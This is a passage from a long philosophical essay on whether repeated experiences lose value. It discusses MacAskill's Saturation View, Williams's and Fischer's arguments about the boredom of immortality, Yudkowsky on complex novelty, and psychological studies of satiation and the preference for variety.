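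MacAskill tentatively suggests a more direct link between lives. Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity or connectedness between a person now and someone later, through a causal chain. MacAskill considers dropping the causal requirement. He thinks that if a teletransporter broke down and a perfect copy of you appeared at the other end by luck, it would intuitively still be you. People far away who are psychologically very similar to you might then count, to some degree, as part of your life. This would explain why only similar lives affect each other's value. But Schwitzgebel thinks that a distant duplicate who arose by chance wouldn't be you. His view seems more plausible if the duplicate is in pain, because you might pity him but would have no reason to expect to feel the pain yourself.

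### Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens

The Saturation View conflicts with separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Suppose a civilisation can create either 100 units of welfare in lives like those of ancient Egyptian temple musicians, or 90 units in lives of an entirely new kind. If few such musicians ever lived, the 100 units are better. If their lives contained a million units, the formula used above implies that another 100 would add only about 25, so the new kind of life is better. The choice could therefore depend on what an archaeologist discovers about musicians who died thousands of years ago and cannot be affected by it.

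Forethought's draft accepts this as part of valuing variety, since variety is a relation among the things that exist. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proved that, given some technical assumptions, the only separable theories are critical-level views. These subtract a fixed amount from each life's welfare and add up the results. The total view is the case where that amount is zero. Anyone who rejects all critical-level views therefore has to give up separability or one of the technical assumptions.

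MacAskill also argues that the violation is mild. If two groups' experiences fall in entirely separate parts of his landscape, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. Each experience affects only a tiny area, so most aliens' experiences would make no difference to what humans should create. He thinks that if trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to take this into account before making another.

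MacAskill can also choose a formula that delays the discount. With f(x) = x/(x + 1), a region with an intensity of 0.5 has a brightness of 0.33, a third less than it would have without a discount. With another formula he gives, x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k), setting k = 10 brings the brightness at 0.5 to within about one part in 10,000 of its undiscounted value. The discount then sets in more suddenly. Raising the intensity from 1 to 2 adds only about 0.07, whereas raising it from 0 to 0.5 adds almost 0.5.

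These replies make it unlikely that ancient Egypt matters to any present decision, but they are less successful against the objection in principle. MacAskill's own case against the total view uses populations far larger than any that has existed, so he can't dismiss a counterexample just because its numbers are enormous. There is also a practical difficulty, because the value of a happy life here could depend on how many similar lives exist beyond the part of the universe we can observe, and nobody knows what is there.

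### If everything already exists

Schwitzgebel thinks an infinite universe is the most natural extension of standard physics, since there is no evidence of an edge and the space we can observe appears to be flat. Such a universe would plausibly contain infinitely many near-duplicates of every person. Every kind of experience that physics allows might then already be saturated, meaning that more instances of it would add no value. One of MacAskill's readers concluded that, in that case, murdering people would not make the world any worse.

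The total view has trouble here too. If the universe already contains infinite happiness, ending world hunger adds a finite amount to infinity, which leaves the total unchanged. If it also contains infinite suffering, the total is undefined. The Saturation View at least gives every world a definite value, and on it a finite improvement can sometimes make a world better. For example, a world with infinitely many copies of one happy life becomes better when a few very different happy lives are added. But adding them makes no difference if those other kinds of life also exist in infinite numbers already, and MacAskill admits that we may well live in a world like that.

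He leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers and infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than any ordinary fraction). If the intensity x rises from an infinite number ω to ω + 1, the formula x/(x + 1) gives an increase in brightness of 1/((ω + 1)(ω + 2)). This is infinitesimal but greater than zero, so another happy life still makes the world very slightly better.

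Uncertainty about what the universe is like could help more. Suppose there is a one per cent chance that the universe is finite and far from saturated. Saving a life would add an ordinary amount of value in that case and almost nothing otherwise, so the expected gain is about a hundredth of the ordinary amount. The same factor applies to every option, so their ranking is the same as it would be if the universe were certainly finite and far from saturated.

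This lets people keep making sensible decisions, but it oddly implies that a murder would make the world noticeably worse only because the universe might be finite. Bostrom rejected Unification partly because it implied that nobody could cause any pain in an infinite universe. On the Saturation View, people can cause pain, but in a saturated universe that pain makes almost no difference to how good things are. Anyone who finds Bostrom's argument convincing should probably find this implication nearly as hard to accept.

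### Cheap suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his theory comes from suffering. If bad experiences follow the same formula as good ones, and 999 million units of one kind of torment already exist, another 1,000 units would lower the value of the world by only about 0.001. A single mildly pleasant experience with a welfare of 0.01, unlike any that already exists, would more than make up for it. If enough torment already exists, such an experience would outweigh any further amount, however large. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem.

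A repeated torment hurts its victims as much as the original hurt theirs, so people who think a billionth copy of a happy afternoon adds very little may still believe that a billionth torture is as bad as the first. They could discount repeated pleasures and count every pain in full. But MacAskill argues that this has bad results too, because only the good would have a limit. A guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could then be better than a guaranteed billion billion galaxies of bliss combined with a minuscule chance of a large enough number of lives barely worse than nothing.

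MacAskill is also somewhat inclined to think that variety makes suffering worse. In Diverse Hell, Satan gives each of an enormous number of people a different torture. In Uniform Hell, the same number of people are all copies of whoever is worst off in Diverse Hell. MacAskill thinks Diverse Hell is worse, even though it contains less suffering, but he is less confident of this than of his similar judgment about happy worlds. Traditional pictures of hell don't settle the matter. Dante's has many kinds of punishment, but this may be because each has to fit a sin. Sisyphus's punishment of pushing a boulder uphill forever is terrifying partly because it never changes.

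In his follow-up, MacAskill says the theory could treat all bad experiences as one type, so that Diverse Hell would no longer be worse for being diverse. But if the total badness of suffering still had a limit, all pain would count toward it. Once enough suffering existed, even an entirely new kind of torture would add little to the total, as more of the same suffering already does under the theory.

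Another option is to set the limit for suffering astronomically far below zero, so that extra suffering adds little badness only in extraordinarily bad worlds. If that limit is further from zero than the limit for happiness, some large and varied population of suffering lives would be so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it. MacAskill isn't sure whether this is a problem or an advantage.

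MacAskill's main defence is that any theory with a limit on badness faces a similar difficulty if it also ranks risky choices by expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to be already within half a unit of the worst possible value. One action would create a life worth 1 unit if the universe is empty, and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. The possible gain is 1 and the possible loss is less than 0.5, so the action has positive expected value. MacAskill is right that this is about as implausible as what his own theory implies. But someone who finds both results unacceptable may prefer to let suffering count without limit, even if tiny chances of vast suffering then dominate every decision.

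### Welfare that depends on other people

All these difficulties come from counting the same amount of welfare differently according to what else exists. One of MacAskill's readers suggests that a supporter of variety may not need to do this. On some pluralist theories, good relationships are part of welfare, and a relationship may be better if the people in it differ. A friendship with your own clone, who knows the same jokes and has made the same mistakes, might be worth much less than an ordinary one. A world of clones would then contain less welfare, so it could be worse than a varied world even on the total view.

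This account is compatible with separability. A person's welfare depends on who her friends are, but each unit of it counts in full, regardless of what happened in ancient Egypt. The account also answers Thornley's objection, because on this account some people benefit from the variety. It also allows a billionth torture to be as bad as the first.

But it supports much less variety than MacAskill wants, because a civilisation could copy whole communities. In a billion copies of one town of 5,000 very different people, everyone could have friends as different from themselves as they wished. The copies would have to stay apart, though, because anyone who visited another town would meet copies of themselves and their family. A civilisation whose people liked to travel would therefore have a reason to make its towns different.

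## Whether rich experiences run out while simple pleasures renew

Someone who travelled among such towns for long enough might find that new towns no longer held anything new for her. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought something like this would happen to anyone who lived for ever. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a court physician tries out an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. In Williams's account, she has been 42 for 300 years. Everything has become joyless, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, point out that the play makes her 37 and 337, but the argument doesn't depend on her exact age.

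Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one that a person has on the assumption that she will go on living, such as a desire for food or pain relief. A categorical desire, such as a wish to finish a novel, can give her a reason to go on living. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct his argument as a dilemma. Given enough time, a person will satisfy each of her categorical desires or lose interest in it. If her character stays the same, she ends up with none and is intolerably bored. If she acquires entirely new ones, she has become so different that her present self has no reason to want that future.

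Williams argued that only certain sorts of thing could make sense to a woman of Elina's character, and that all of those sorts had already happened to her. His argument doesn't depend on a shortage of events, since composers wrote new operas throughout her 300 years.

Three hundred years seems a short time for this to happen to everyone. Connie Rosati, whom Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote, observes that some people find almost everything interesting and that others are content with very little. A. G. Gorman defends Williams against several objections but thinks his argument supports only the weaker conclusion that, although some people with unusual psychologies might enjoy an endless life, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

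### Pleasures that exhaust themselves

John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994; Polish translation, Fischer, 2016). He thinks Williams overlooked a difference between two kinds of pleasure. Someone afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney to prove that she can, feel proud and deeply satisfied, and have no wish to climb it again. Fischer calls such pleasures self-exhausting. Other pleasures are repeatable, because a person can find them completely satisfying and still want them again later. His examples include sex, good food, great paintings and music, and his favourite is Bach's second partita for solo violin.

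Repeatable pleasures need to be spaced out. Fischer admits that anyone would tire of eating lobster thermidor three times a day. But an endless life, like an ordinary one, needn't consist of a single activity, and it could have dull stretches and still be worth living.

Fischer's division between repeatable pleasures and those that run out doesn't match the contrast between rich experiences and simple pleasures. The partita is a rich experience and, for Fischer, a repeatable pleasure. A whoopee cushion gives a simple pleasure that most adults tire of quickly. Fischer doubts that repeatable pleasures are always nobler, more complex or more intense than other pleasures, and he doesn't know why some pleasures are repeatable.

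Someone who hears a partita for the ten-thousandth time might enjoy it as much as ever without noticing anything new. For Bostrom's purposes, the partita would then be a simple pleasure, like a cup of tea. Such lasting enjoyment is still a good answer to Williams, who asked whether anyone would have a reason to go on living, but it doesn't answer someone who wants discovery to continue. Fischer agrees that a life of good meals, beautiful music and regular sex would leave out much of what people value most.

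The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines a person who has seen billions of great works of art and got everything they have to offer. The works she hasn't seen are "not new in a way that can still engage you afresh". Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think Kagan may be treating art as a source of information. They point out how odd it would be to say that a person with enough friends had got everything that friends have to offer.

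Pereira and Timmerman suggest that Kagan's view needs a threshold, a number of repetitions after which satisfying a desire again adds nothing. They object that no plausible principle seems to fix the number. But interest could fade without ever reaching zero. Suppose a reader's first novel is worth 1 unit, her second a half, her third a third, and so on. The total has no ceiling, but a novel a day for a billion years would be worth only about 27 units. If a cup of tea is always worth 0.01 units, it is worth more than any novel after the hundredth. Most keen readers still look forward to their 101st novel, so this decline is too steep, but any decline towards zero would eventually make another novel worth less than the tea. Laboratory studies of satiation can't run for the centuries needed to find out when.

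Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also reply that the supply keeps growing. By the time an immortal has read every good existing novel, people will have written more, and new diseases will need cures. In Bostrom's solved world, machines would handle the diseases, so only the new novels would still give an immortal a reason to go on. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin concede that the fundamental truths of science might be finite. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) suggests that it is hard to picture a scientist exhausting her desire to understand the universe. Such exhaustion is easier to picture if machines have already found the answers and she only has to read them.

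### How interestingness changes with age

Bostrom separates interestingness from boredom, so he can ask how interesting a life is even if nobody is ever bored. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he concedes that his lectures will probably give his students less interestingness than the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. If meaning depends on new experience, a one-year-old has an advantage because so little has happened to her before.

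The size of the advantage depends on how learning is measured. A toddler who goes from 50 words to 100 doubles her vocabulary. An adult with 30,000 words who learns another 300 has learned six times as many new words, but his vocabulary has grown by only one per cent. If each doubling is equally interesting, childhood may well hold the largest share of a life's interestingness. Five doublings would take the toddler from 50 words to 1,600, but the adult would need to reach 960,000 to match them. Bostrom consoles adults by noting that they now think at a much higher absolute level. He adds that people may miss childhood for other reasons, such as having parents to protect them and no bills to pay.

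A person who lived long enough might exhaust the whole range of possible art, though Bostrom isn't sure. He suggests that people could then alter their standards slightly and learn to draw finer distinctions. This could mean noticing differences that were there all along, as a wine taster does when she learns to tell neighbouring vineyards apart. It could also mean only relaxing the standard for what counts as new, as someone does when she decides that tea from a slightly bluer cup is a new experience. Relaxing the standard can always make another experience count as new, which is a reason to doubt that it achieves much.

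Bostrom also considers a life that has stopped growing. He compares it to a living kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing according to fixed rules and within fixed bounds. Such a life would stay the same at one level but be endlessly new at others. For example, a family can eat dinner in the same chairs for forty years and never have the same conversation twice. This can satisfy someone who wants new conversations, but it will eventually feel too limited to anyone who wants new ways of conversing.

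### Table legs and larger minds

In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as a computer program and can redesign his own mind. Peer proved new results in group theory, wrote over 300 comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain before he began carving table legs. He has carved 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Bostrom's 162,330th cup of tea is probably an allusion to him.

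Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying. He would carve one table leg if he could learn something non-obvious from it, but Peer learns nothing new from his 162,329th. Yudkowsky reads the story as implying that after a few centuries of mathematics and opera, Peer would have nothing better left to do. One of his readers disagrees, because the software assigns Peer's hobbies at random and could have picked table legs while plenty of mathematics remained.

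Yudkowsky accepts part of what he takes Egan to imply, writing that "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun". A person can learn the idea of parity from her first Rubik's Cube, along with the idea of a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second scrambled cube may still be hard, but she already has these ideas, and she probably won't learn anything as fundamental even from a larger or four-dimensional cube.

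This seems to imply that cleverer creatures run out sooner. Yudkowsky answers that a chimpanzee can't understand the cube at all. The problems worth a mind's attention lie between the trivial and the impossible. As the mind learns, some problems become too easy, but others that were impossible become merely very hard. A larger mind can also represent more problems. He says the number grows as 2ᴺ for a mind of size N, and even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only as N², there would be more than anyone could use.

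If the number of enjoyable problems grows with the square of a mind's size (N²), larger minds take longer to run out only if the speed at which they solve problems grows more slowly than that. A mind ten times as large would have a hundred times as many problems. These would last ten times as long if it solved them ten times as fast, but only a tenth as long if it solved them a thousand times as fast. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that larger minds have more to enjoy, but he doesn't prove that the supply grows faster than the speed at which they use it up.

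Yudkowsky uses the Busy Beaver numbers to suggest that deep insights might never run out. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that follows a fixed table of rules. The Nth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a machine with N states can take before stopping, when started on a blank tape. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Yudkowsky wrote that people believed the fifth to be 47,176,870, and an online collaboration proved this in 2024. He gives a lower bound for the sixth that has 2,880 digits.

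No single program can compute all these numbers. Such a program could be used to determine whether any given machine ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every machine. Yudkowsky infers that the record-breaking machines may provide an endless series of insights that nobody could derive from earlier ones. He calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

His caution seems right, because a result can be impossible to predict and still be dull. One of his readers couldn't see why solving an arbitrary mathematical problem was any better than turning another table leg. The analogy also assumes unlimited time and growth. A mind of fixed size has a finite number of possible states, so if it lived for ever it would have to repeat itself, even if there were more mathematics to discover. In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) also leave the question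 open. They argue that there is an infinite amount to know, but they can't prove that an infinite amount of it would be fun for any human mind.

### How many works there are

A listener who wanted one new piece of music a day for a billion years would need about 3.65 × 10¹¹ pieces. If a piece is a sequence of 100 notes, each with one of 12 pitches, there are 12¹⁰⁰ possible pieces, or about 8 × 10¹⁰⁷. Including variations in rhythm, harmony and instruments would make the number much larger. Even if only one in 10⁹⁰ of the 100-note sequences were worth hearing, there would be more than two million for every day of the billion years.

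The limit therefore depends on how many sequences a listener counts as different, not on how many exist. For any sequence, 1,100 others differ from it by a single note, and most people would hear nearly all of them as the same tune with a mistake.

Suppose Ada hears every piece of music as five sections, each belonging to one of ten kinds. She can then hear 10⁵ = 100,000 different pieces, and at one a day she runs out after 274 years, a little sooner than Elina Makropulos did. Ben hears every piece as ten phrases, each belonging to one of twelve kinds. He has 12¹⁰ different pieces, or about 62 billion, which last 170 million years at the same rate. If he learns to distinguish twenty kinds of phrase, he has about 10 trillion pieces, enough for 28 billion years. Bostrom's finer distinctions can therefore extend Ben's supply enormously, provided he cares about them.

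How long people live also matters. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin cite an estimate by the longevity researcher Steven Austad that someone immune to ageing and disease would live for 5,775 years on average before dying in an accident. That is long enough for about 2.1 million pieces. By then, Ada would have gone through all her pieces 21 times, while Ben would still have nearly all of his left.

The number of works may still overstate how much there is to discover, because different works can teach the same thing. Suppose music contains 10,000 insights and Ada hears a new piece each day that conveys one of them at random. After 27 years she has heard about 10,000 pieces, and the next one has a 37 per cent chance of teaching her something new. After 274 years that chance has fallen to about one in 22,000, so she has almost nothing left to learn even if she never hears the same piece twice.

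### Forgetting, growing and editing out boredom

Ada could start again if she had forgotten the early pieces by the time she finished. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw, whom Pereira and Timmerman discuss, points out that being bored by a twentieth *Hamlet* depends on remembering the other nineteen. Human memory is poor enough that an immortal might never get bored this way.

Over a billion years, though, Ada would go through her 100,000 pieces about 3.65 million times. Roy Perrett finds this sort of life "nauseating". He argues that in an endless life of forgetting, a person either never reaches a given goal or has already reached it infinitely many times. A hedonist can reply that each round is as enjoyable as the last. Schwitzgebel's goldfish, which forgets each lap of its pool, doesn't mind the repetition either. But Ada loses whatever depends on memory, including progress in understanding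 music and any friendship built on what she and a friend have heard together. She could try to forget selectively. Ziesche and Yampolskiy note that it can be fun to watch a film again after forgetting the plot, but frustrating to relearn the vocabulary of a language. To make *Hamlet* fully new, she would have to forget what she had learned from it as well as the plot.

Yudkowsky prefers growth, because a mind that keeps getting larger can keep its memories and move on to problems it couldn't previously understand. He admits that such a mind would leave each stage of growth after exploring only a tiny fraction of what was there. It might also lose its taste for what it once loved, as people usually do with nursery rhymes.

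Williams would say that growth sacrifices the person herself. A case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan supports him. A twenty-year-old woman has an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty happy years, but she would hate the sports she now likes, love music she now despises and lose touch with her closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate over the treatment or refuse it.

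But the change in this case is sudden. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a long life to a rope, in which no thread runs the whole length but the threads overlap. Marya Schechtman objects that a person can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly, and Pereira and Timmerman add the example of gradually becoming obsessed with golf. Fischer's condition seems more useful than the speed of the change. He thinks a person can value a future in which her character changes through her own reflection on her experiences, but not one in which somebody brainwashes her. David Benatar points out that Williams's argument would otherwise have an absurd implication. A small child has almost none of the desires she will have at forty, so she would have no reason to grow up.

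David Pearce, who advocates gradients of bliss, expects technology to make boredom "neurochemically impossible". Elina could take a drug that made singing delightful again. This might keep her character more stable than growth would, since it would restore an old desire instead of replacing it. An engineer could go further and make her love something she had never cared about, as with Peer. Yudkowsky thinks that at that point she might as well learn to love tic-tac-toe.

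Editing out boredom removes a useful signal. A bored person is often right that she has nothing more to learn from what she is doing, and without the feeling she may never look for anything else. A narrower edit could remove the weariness of repetition but leave curiosity intact, so that Fischer could enjoy his partita every morning and still seek out new composers. The loss would then be much smaller. But this would solve only part of the problem, because even a curious person can't find insights that don't exist.

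Thaddeus Metz gives another reason to distinguish boredom from a lack of value. He imagines that Mother Teresa was bored by every moment of her work with the poor, and thinks her life would still have been meaningful because she helped so many people. If he is right, removing boredom from an empty life may not be enough to make it meaningful. Some of Yudkowsky's readers don't share his horror, though. One is more disturbed by the idea of proving useless theorems for ever than by endless artificial bliss.

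### One person and a whole civilisation

Bayesian Investor reports that Bostrom asks whether very long lives or enormous populations would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting. These are separate problems. The table shows how long the pieces in the earlier examples would last one person, and how long they would last ten billion people if each chose a different piece every day.

| How people hear music | Different pieces | One person | Ten billion people |
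|---|---|---|---|
| Five sections, ten kinds of each | 100,000 | 274 years | less than a second |
| Ten phrases, twelve kinds of each | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ | 170 million years | 6 days |
| Ten phrases, twenty kinds of each | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 28 billion years | 2.8 years |
| All 100 notes, twelve pitches | 8 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁰⁵ years | 2 × 10⁹⁵ years |

A civilisation of people like Ben would therefore use up its music in a week, although none of its members would have heard more than seven pieces. After that, nobody could make or hear a kind of piece that was new to everyone, but people could still hear kinds that were new to them, and every newborn child would have all of them left to hear. Similarly, only one person could be the first to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but students still enjoy following Euclid's proof. Euler found a different proof about 2,000 years later, which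 Ziesche and Yampolskiy count as a separate source of fun because the method was new, even though the result wasn't.

One of Yudkowsky's readers thinks that technology could merge the two problems. If people could copy insights from one brain to another, learning them the slow way would feel like pretending, and only an insight new to everyone would be worth the effort. This may be true of people who value victory, but pianists still learn to play the *Goldberg Variations* even though they could listen to a recording.

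A civilisation could keep its art fresh by letting people die and having children to whom it is new. This fits Williams's view that people are lucky to be able to die. But the civilisation would give up very long lives, and its many first readings of *Hamlet* would closely resemble one another. On the Saturation View, the billionth such reading would add less value than the first, even if the play was new to the reader.

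On the Saturation View, a civilisation can also exhaust the value of tea, even though a person can go on enjoying it for ever. This would probably happen sooner with tea than with plays, since cups of tea are much more alike than plays are.

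## What experiments show about repetition and variety

Bostrom's comparison of tea with Shakespeare is about value, but it suggests that people will keep enjoying simple pleasures and grow tired of rich ones, a prediction psychologists can test. Most of the relevant experiments measure satiation, which consumer researcher Joseph Redden defines as a drop in enjoyment with repeated consumption. Satiation happens within one person, whereas saturation, in MacAskill's theory, affects how much an experience adds to the world and could happen even if nobody's enjoyment ever fell.

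### Simple pleasures wear off too

Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, concludes from a review of the research that nearly everyone comes to enjoy nearly every experience less after enough repetition. In a common experiment, people taste and rate several foods, eat one of them until they choose to stop, and then rate them all again. Their rating of the food they ate drops much more than their ratings of the others. The drop can come within a couple of minutes, too soon for digestion to explain it. People can tire of a song just as quickly. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, played people a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession, and the listeners' enjoyment had clearly fallen after the sixth play.

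The repetitions in these experiments come within minutes, whereas Bostrom's 162,330 cups of tea work out at about two a day for 200 years. Whether the tea stays enjoyable therefore depends on whether enjoyment recovers between cups. In one study that Redden cites, people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks and showed no satiation. But Dutch participants in another study grew considerably tired of pasta with a curry meat sauce when they ate it once a week for ten weeks. Redden also reports that people who had heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times seemed to have recovered very little of their enjoyment three weeks later. So enjoyment of simple pleasures often recovers, but a week isn't always long enough.

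Redden thinks people probably tire of complex experiences more slowly than simple ones, so they would enjoy an elaborate composition for longer than a plain acoustic piece. He admits that researchers haven't tested this widely. If he is right, enjoyment of Shakespeare should fade more slowly than enjoyment of tea, which is the opposite of the prediction. The prediction could still be true of interestingness, because someone might enjoy a fortieth *Hamlet* without learning anything from it.

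### Labels, memories and breaks

How quickly people satiate depends partly on how they think about what they are consuming. Redden (2008), in *Reducing Satiation*, gave people jelly beans labelled either specifically, such as "cherry" or "orange", or just "jelly bean". Everyone ate the same assortment, but enjoyment fell more slowly with the specific labels. He found the same effect in three studies. The specific labels drew attention to existing differences, which is some evidence for Bostrom's idea that people could keep experience fresh by learning to draw finer distinctions. But the evidence covers only one sitting, and exact copies would have no differences to label.

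Memory also affects satiation. In a pilot study and two experiments, Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009), in *Variety Amnesia*, found that people who had tired of something recovered faster if they recalled the variety of alternatives they had consumed in the past. Someone tired of a song, for example, could think about other songs she had listened to. People didn't do this unless prompted. Imagination can also cause satiation. Larson, Redden and Elder, in *Satiation from sensory simulation*, found that people who repeatedly rated pictures of foods then enjoyed similar-tasting foods less. In another study, two patients with amnesia ate a second lunch 10 to 30 minutes after their first and usually started on a third. Their behaviour fits the idea that satiation depends on memory, though it doesn't show how much they enjoyed the meals.

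If so, satiation may largely result from how human minds keep track of the past, and a civilisation that could redesign minds might be able to remove it. Hedonists can accept all these findings, because they already suppose that the pleasure in hedonium never fades.

For people as they are now, whether variety increases enjoyment can depend on whether there are short breaks between experiences. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, asked 106 people from an online panel to pick their three favourite songs from a list of 21. Some then heard their top choice nine times, while others heard a random mix of all three. People who heard the mix enjoyed the session more when the songs played back to back, but when there was a one-minute gap between songs, people who heard only their favourite enjoyed it more, and their enjoyment did not decline significantly over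 the nine plays.

Participants who had gaps in their listening, during which they watched a progress bar or solved anagrams, enjoyed the session less on average than people who had no gaps. The experiment shows that spacing can reverse the ranking of a varied and a repetitive playlist, though it tested only three songs that each listener already liked.

### Going round the museum again

People may enjoy repeating rich experiences more than they expect. The psychologist Ed O'Brien tested this in seven studies with 3,356 participants in total. For the first, which he describes in *Bored?* (2026), his assistants waited outside a genetics exhibit at a Chicago science museum, where visitors could see chicks in an incubator and learn how cloning works. Visitors rated the exhibit from 1 to 7 as they left. The assistants then asked some of them, chosen at random, to predict how much they would enjoy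 going straight round again, and asked the rest to do so and rate the second visit.

The first group expected the second visit to be duller. According to Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*, those who made a second visit enjoyed it as much as the first. O'Brien got similar results with a film and a video game. Enjoyment fell in some of these cases, but always by less than people had predicted.

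O'Brien (2019), in *Enjoy It Again*, then compared two explanations. People might not foresee the pleasure of familiarity, or they might not foresee how many details they would notice that they had missed the first time. The evidence favoured the second explanation. The error in prediction depended on how complex the material was, and the amount of novelty people found in it helped explain the error.

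A second visit to a museum is quite different from a second run of a digital mind from the same starting state, because the visitor remembers the chicks and has attention to spare for the cloning. But she will eventually run out of new things to notice. Suppose an exhibit has 60 details and each visit reveals half of those she hasn't yet noticed. She finds 30 on the first visit, 15 on the second and fewer than one on the sixth. O'Brien's results are good evidence that people underestimate how much they will enjoy a second visit, but they don't show how much people would enjoy a hundredth.

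These results are a fair warning that people can misjudge experiences they only imagine. A hedonist might argue that, just as visitors exaggerate how dull it would be to see an exhibit twice, philosophers who object to a future of endless repetition may exaggerate how dull it would be to live the same wonderful hour a trillion times. But O'Brien thinks visitors make this mistake because they overlook the new things they would find on a second visit, and exact copies of an hour would contain nothing new.

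O'Brien told reporters that "in many cases, the novel option is better", according to The Citizen's *You're more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds*, and his 2026 review still describes the fading of pleasure with repetition as robust. Very small changes can make a familiar pleasure fresh again, though the effect may not last. In one study the review covers, participants ate popcorn one kernel at a time. People using chopsticks enjoyed it more than people using their fingers in the first round, but not in the second, because eating with chopsticks was no longer new.

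Another of his studies suggests that the purpose of an activity affects how long its pleasure lasts. Participants received $25 and spent $5 a day for five days, repeating the same purchase as closely as they could. Many of those who spent it on themselves bought the same coffee each day, and many of those who spent it on others put the money in the same café's tip jar. Happiness faded faster among those who spent it on themselves, and a daily coffee is about as close as these experiments come to Bostrom's cup of tea.

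### Songs on repeat

Fischer counted listening to music among the repeatable pleasures, and a survey by the psychologist Frederick Conrad and colleagues gives him some support. In autumn 2013 they asked 204 people, mostly in their thirties or younger, which song they were "listening to most often these days". The average participant had played it more than 300 times, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). Fradera (2018) adds in *Psychologists have explored why we sometimes like listening to the same song* that 86 per cent played their song at least once a week and almost half played it daily. Sixty per cent liked to play it again as soon as it finished.

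On average, people had played their song about 175 times if it made them feel happy and energetic, 515 times if it made them feel calm, and 790 times if it was bittersweet. Bittersweet songs were also the most likely to produce a deep connection, and listeners could replay more of the song in their heads. This fits Redden's guess that complex experiences last longer, if a mixture of sadness and pleasure counts as complexity. But people may form deeper connections with songs because they have played them more often.

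The survey also asked only about the song each person was currently playing most, so it missed songs they had loved but dropped after 50 plays. The counts were participants' own estimates, and even 790 plays is only about two years of daily listening. Nobody knows whether the same listener would still want the song after 162,330 plays.

Streaming records avoid the problem of memory. In *Ex2Vec* (2023), the probability that users listened to a track on a new album first rose and then fell as they heard it more. For classic rock, which many listeners presumably knew already, it fell from the start. The rise and fall matches an older analysis, summarised in *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), of 268 curves from 81 articles on how liking changes with exposure. It found that, on average, people like a thing more over the first few exposures and then like it less.

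A first encounter is therefore often not the most enjoyable one. This is consistent with the Saturation View, in which the first experience of a kind adds the most value for a given amount of welfare. If a listener's fifth hearing brings her more welfare than her first, it can also add more value to the world, as long as few similar experiences exist. Streaming data are limited evidence, since people may stop playing a song because a friend has recommended a better one.

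### Giving up enjoyment for variety

People sometimes choose variety even when they would enjoy repetition more. Ratner and colleagues showed this in an experiment that Brown and Feinberg later reanalysed in *A Variety of Effects* (2004). On 20 occasions, each of 59 participants chose a song to hear and rated it out of 100. Half the time they chose from three songs, and half the time from six, including three they had earlier rated low. Participants chose a favourite 50 per cent of the time from sets of three but only 35 per cent from sets of six, although the researchers had expected them to ignore the low-rated songs. They also enjoyed the songs less when choosing from six.

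However, after adjusting statistically for which songs people chose, Brown and Feinberg estimated in their working paper that the same song scored about 12 points higher when it came from a set of six. Having more to choose from may have made each song more enjoyable, even though it led people to pick worse ones.

These choices could be evidence that people value variety for its own sake. Someone who cared only about enjoyment would have no reason to switch to a song she liked less, unless the switch made her favourite more enjoyable later. Ratner and colleagues tested for this contrast effect and found none. We would also expect the diner who tries a new restaurant on her last night in town to accept less enjoyment for the sake of variety.

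But people may switch because they wrongly expect to get bored. In a second experiment, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein had 70 students fill a playlist of ten pieces of classical music. Some chose all ten in advance and others chose each piece just before hearing it. When the pieces were two minutes apart, those who chose in advance picked more variety and enjoyed the music less. A third experiment used photographs of beaches, with usable data from 138 students. Those who chose each photograph as they went rated the session 1.34 on average, on a scale from −4 to +4, while those who planned ahead rated it −0.06. The longer the gaps between photographs, the larger the difference. The planners seem to have imagined the pictures following one another without a break.

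O'Brien found that the same mistake made people willing to pay for variety. After watching a short virtual walking tour of a city, 92 per cent of participants in one study chose to see a new city rather than the first one again. Most would give up some of their fee to avoid the repeat, about 12 per cent on average. O'Brien had set up the choice so that participants were trying to maximise enjoyment, and in that setting the repeat would have been just as enjoyable. Many might have kept their money if they had known this, so their willingness to pay is poor evidence that they thought variety was good in itself.

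People could also want variety because it leaves them with better memories. AcaWiki's *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* describes two experiments in which Ratner and colleagues compared people's ratings during a sequence of songs with their ratings afterwards. With short sequences, people preferred the less varied one at both times. With longer sequences, they enjoyed the varied one less while it was playing but rated it higher afterwards.

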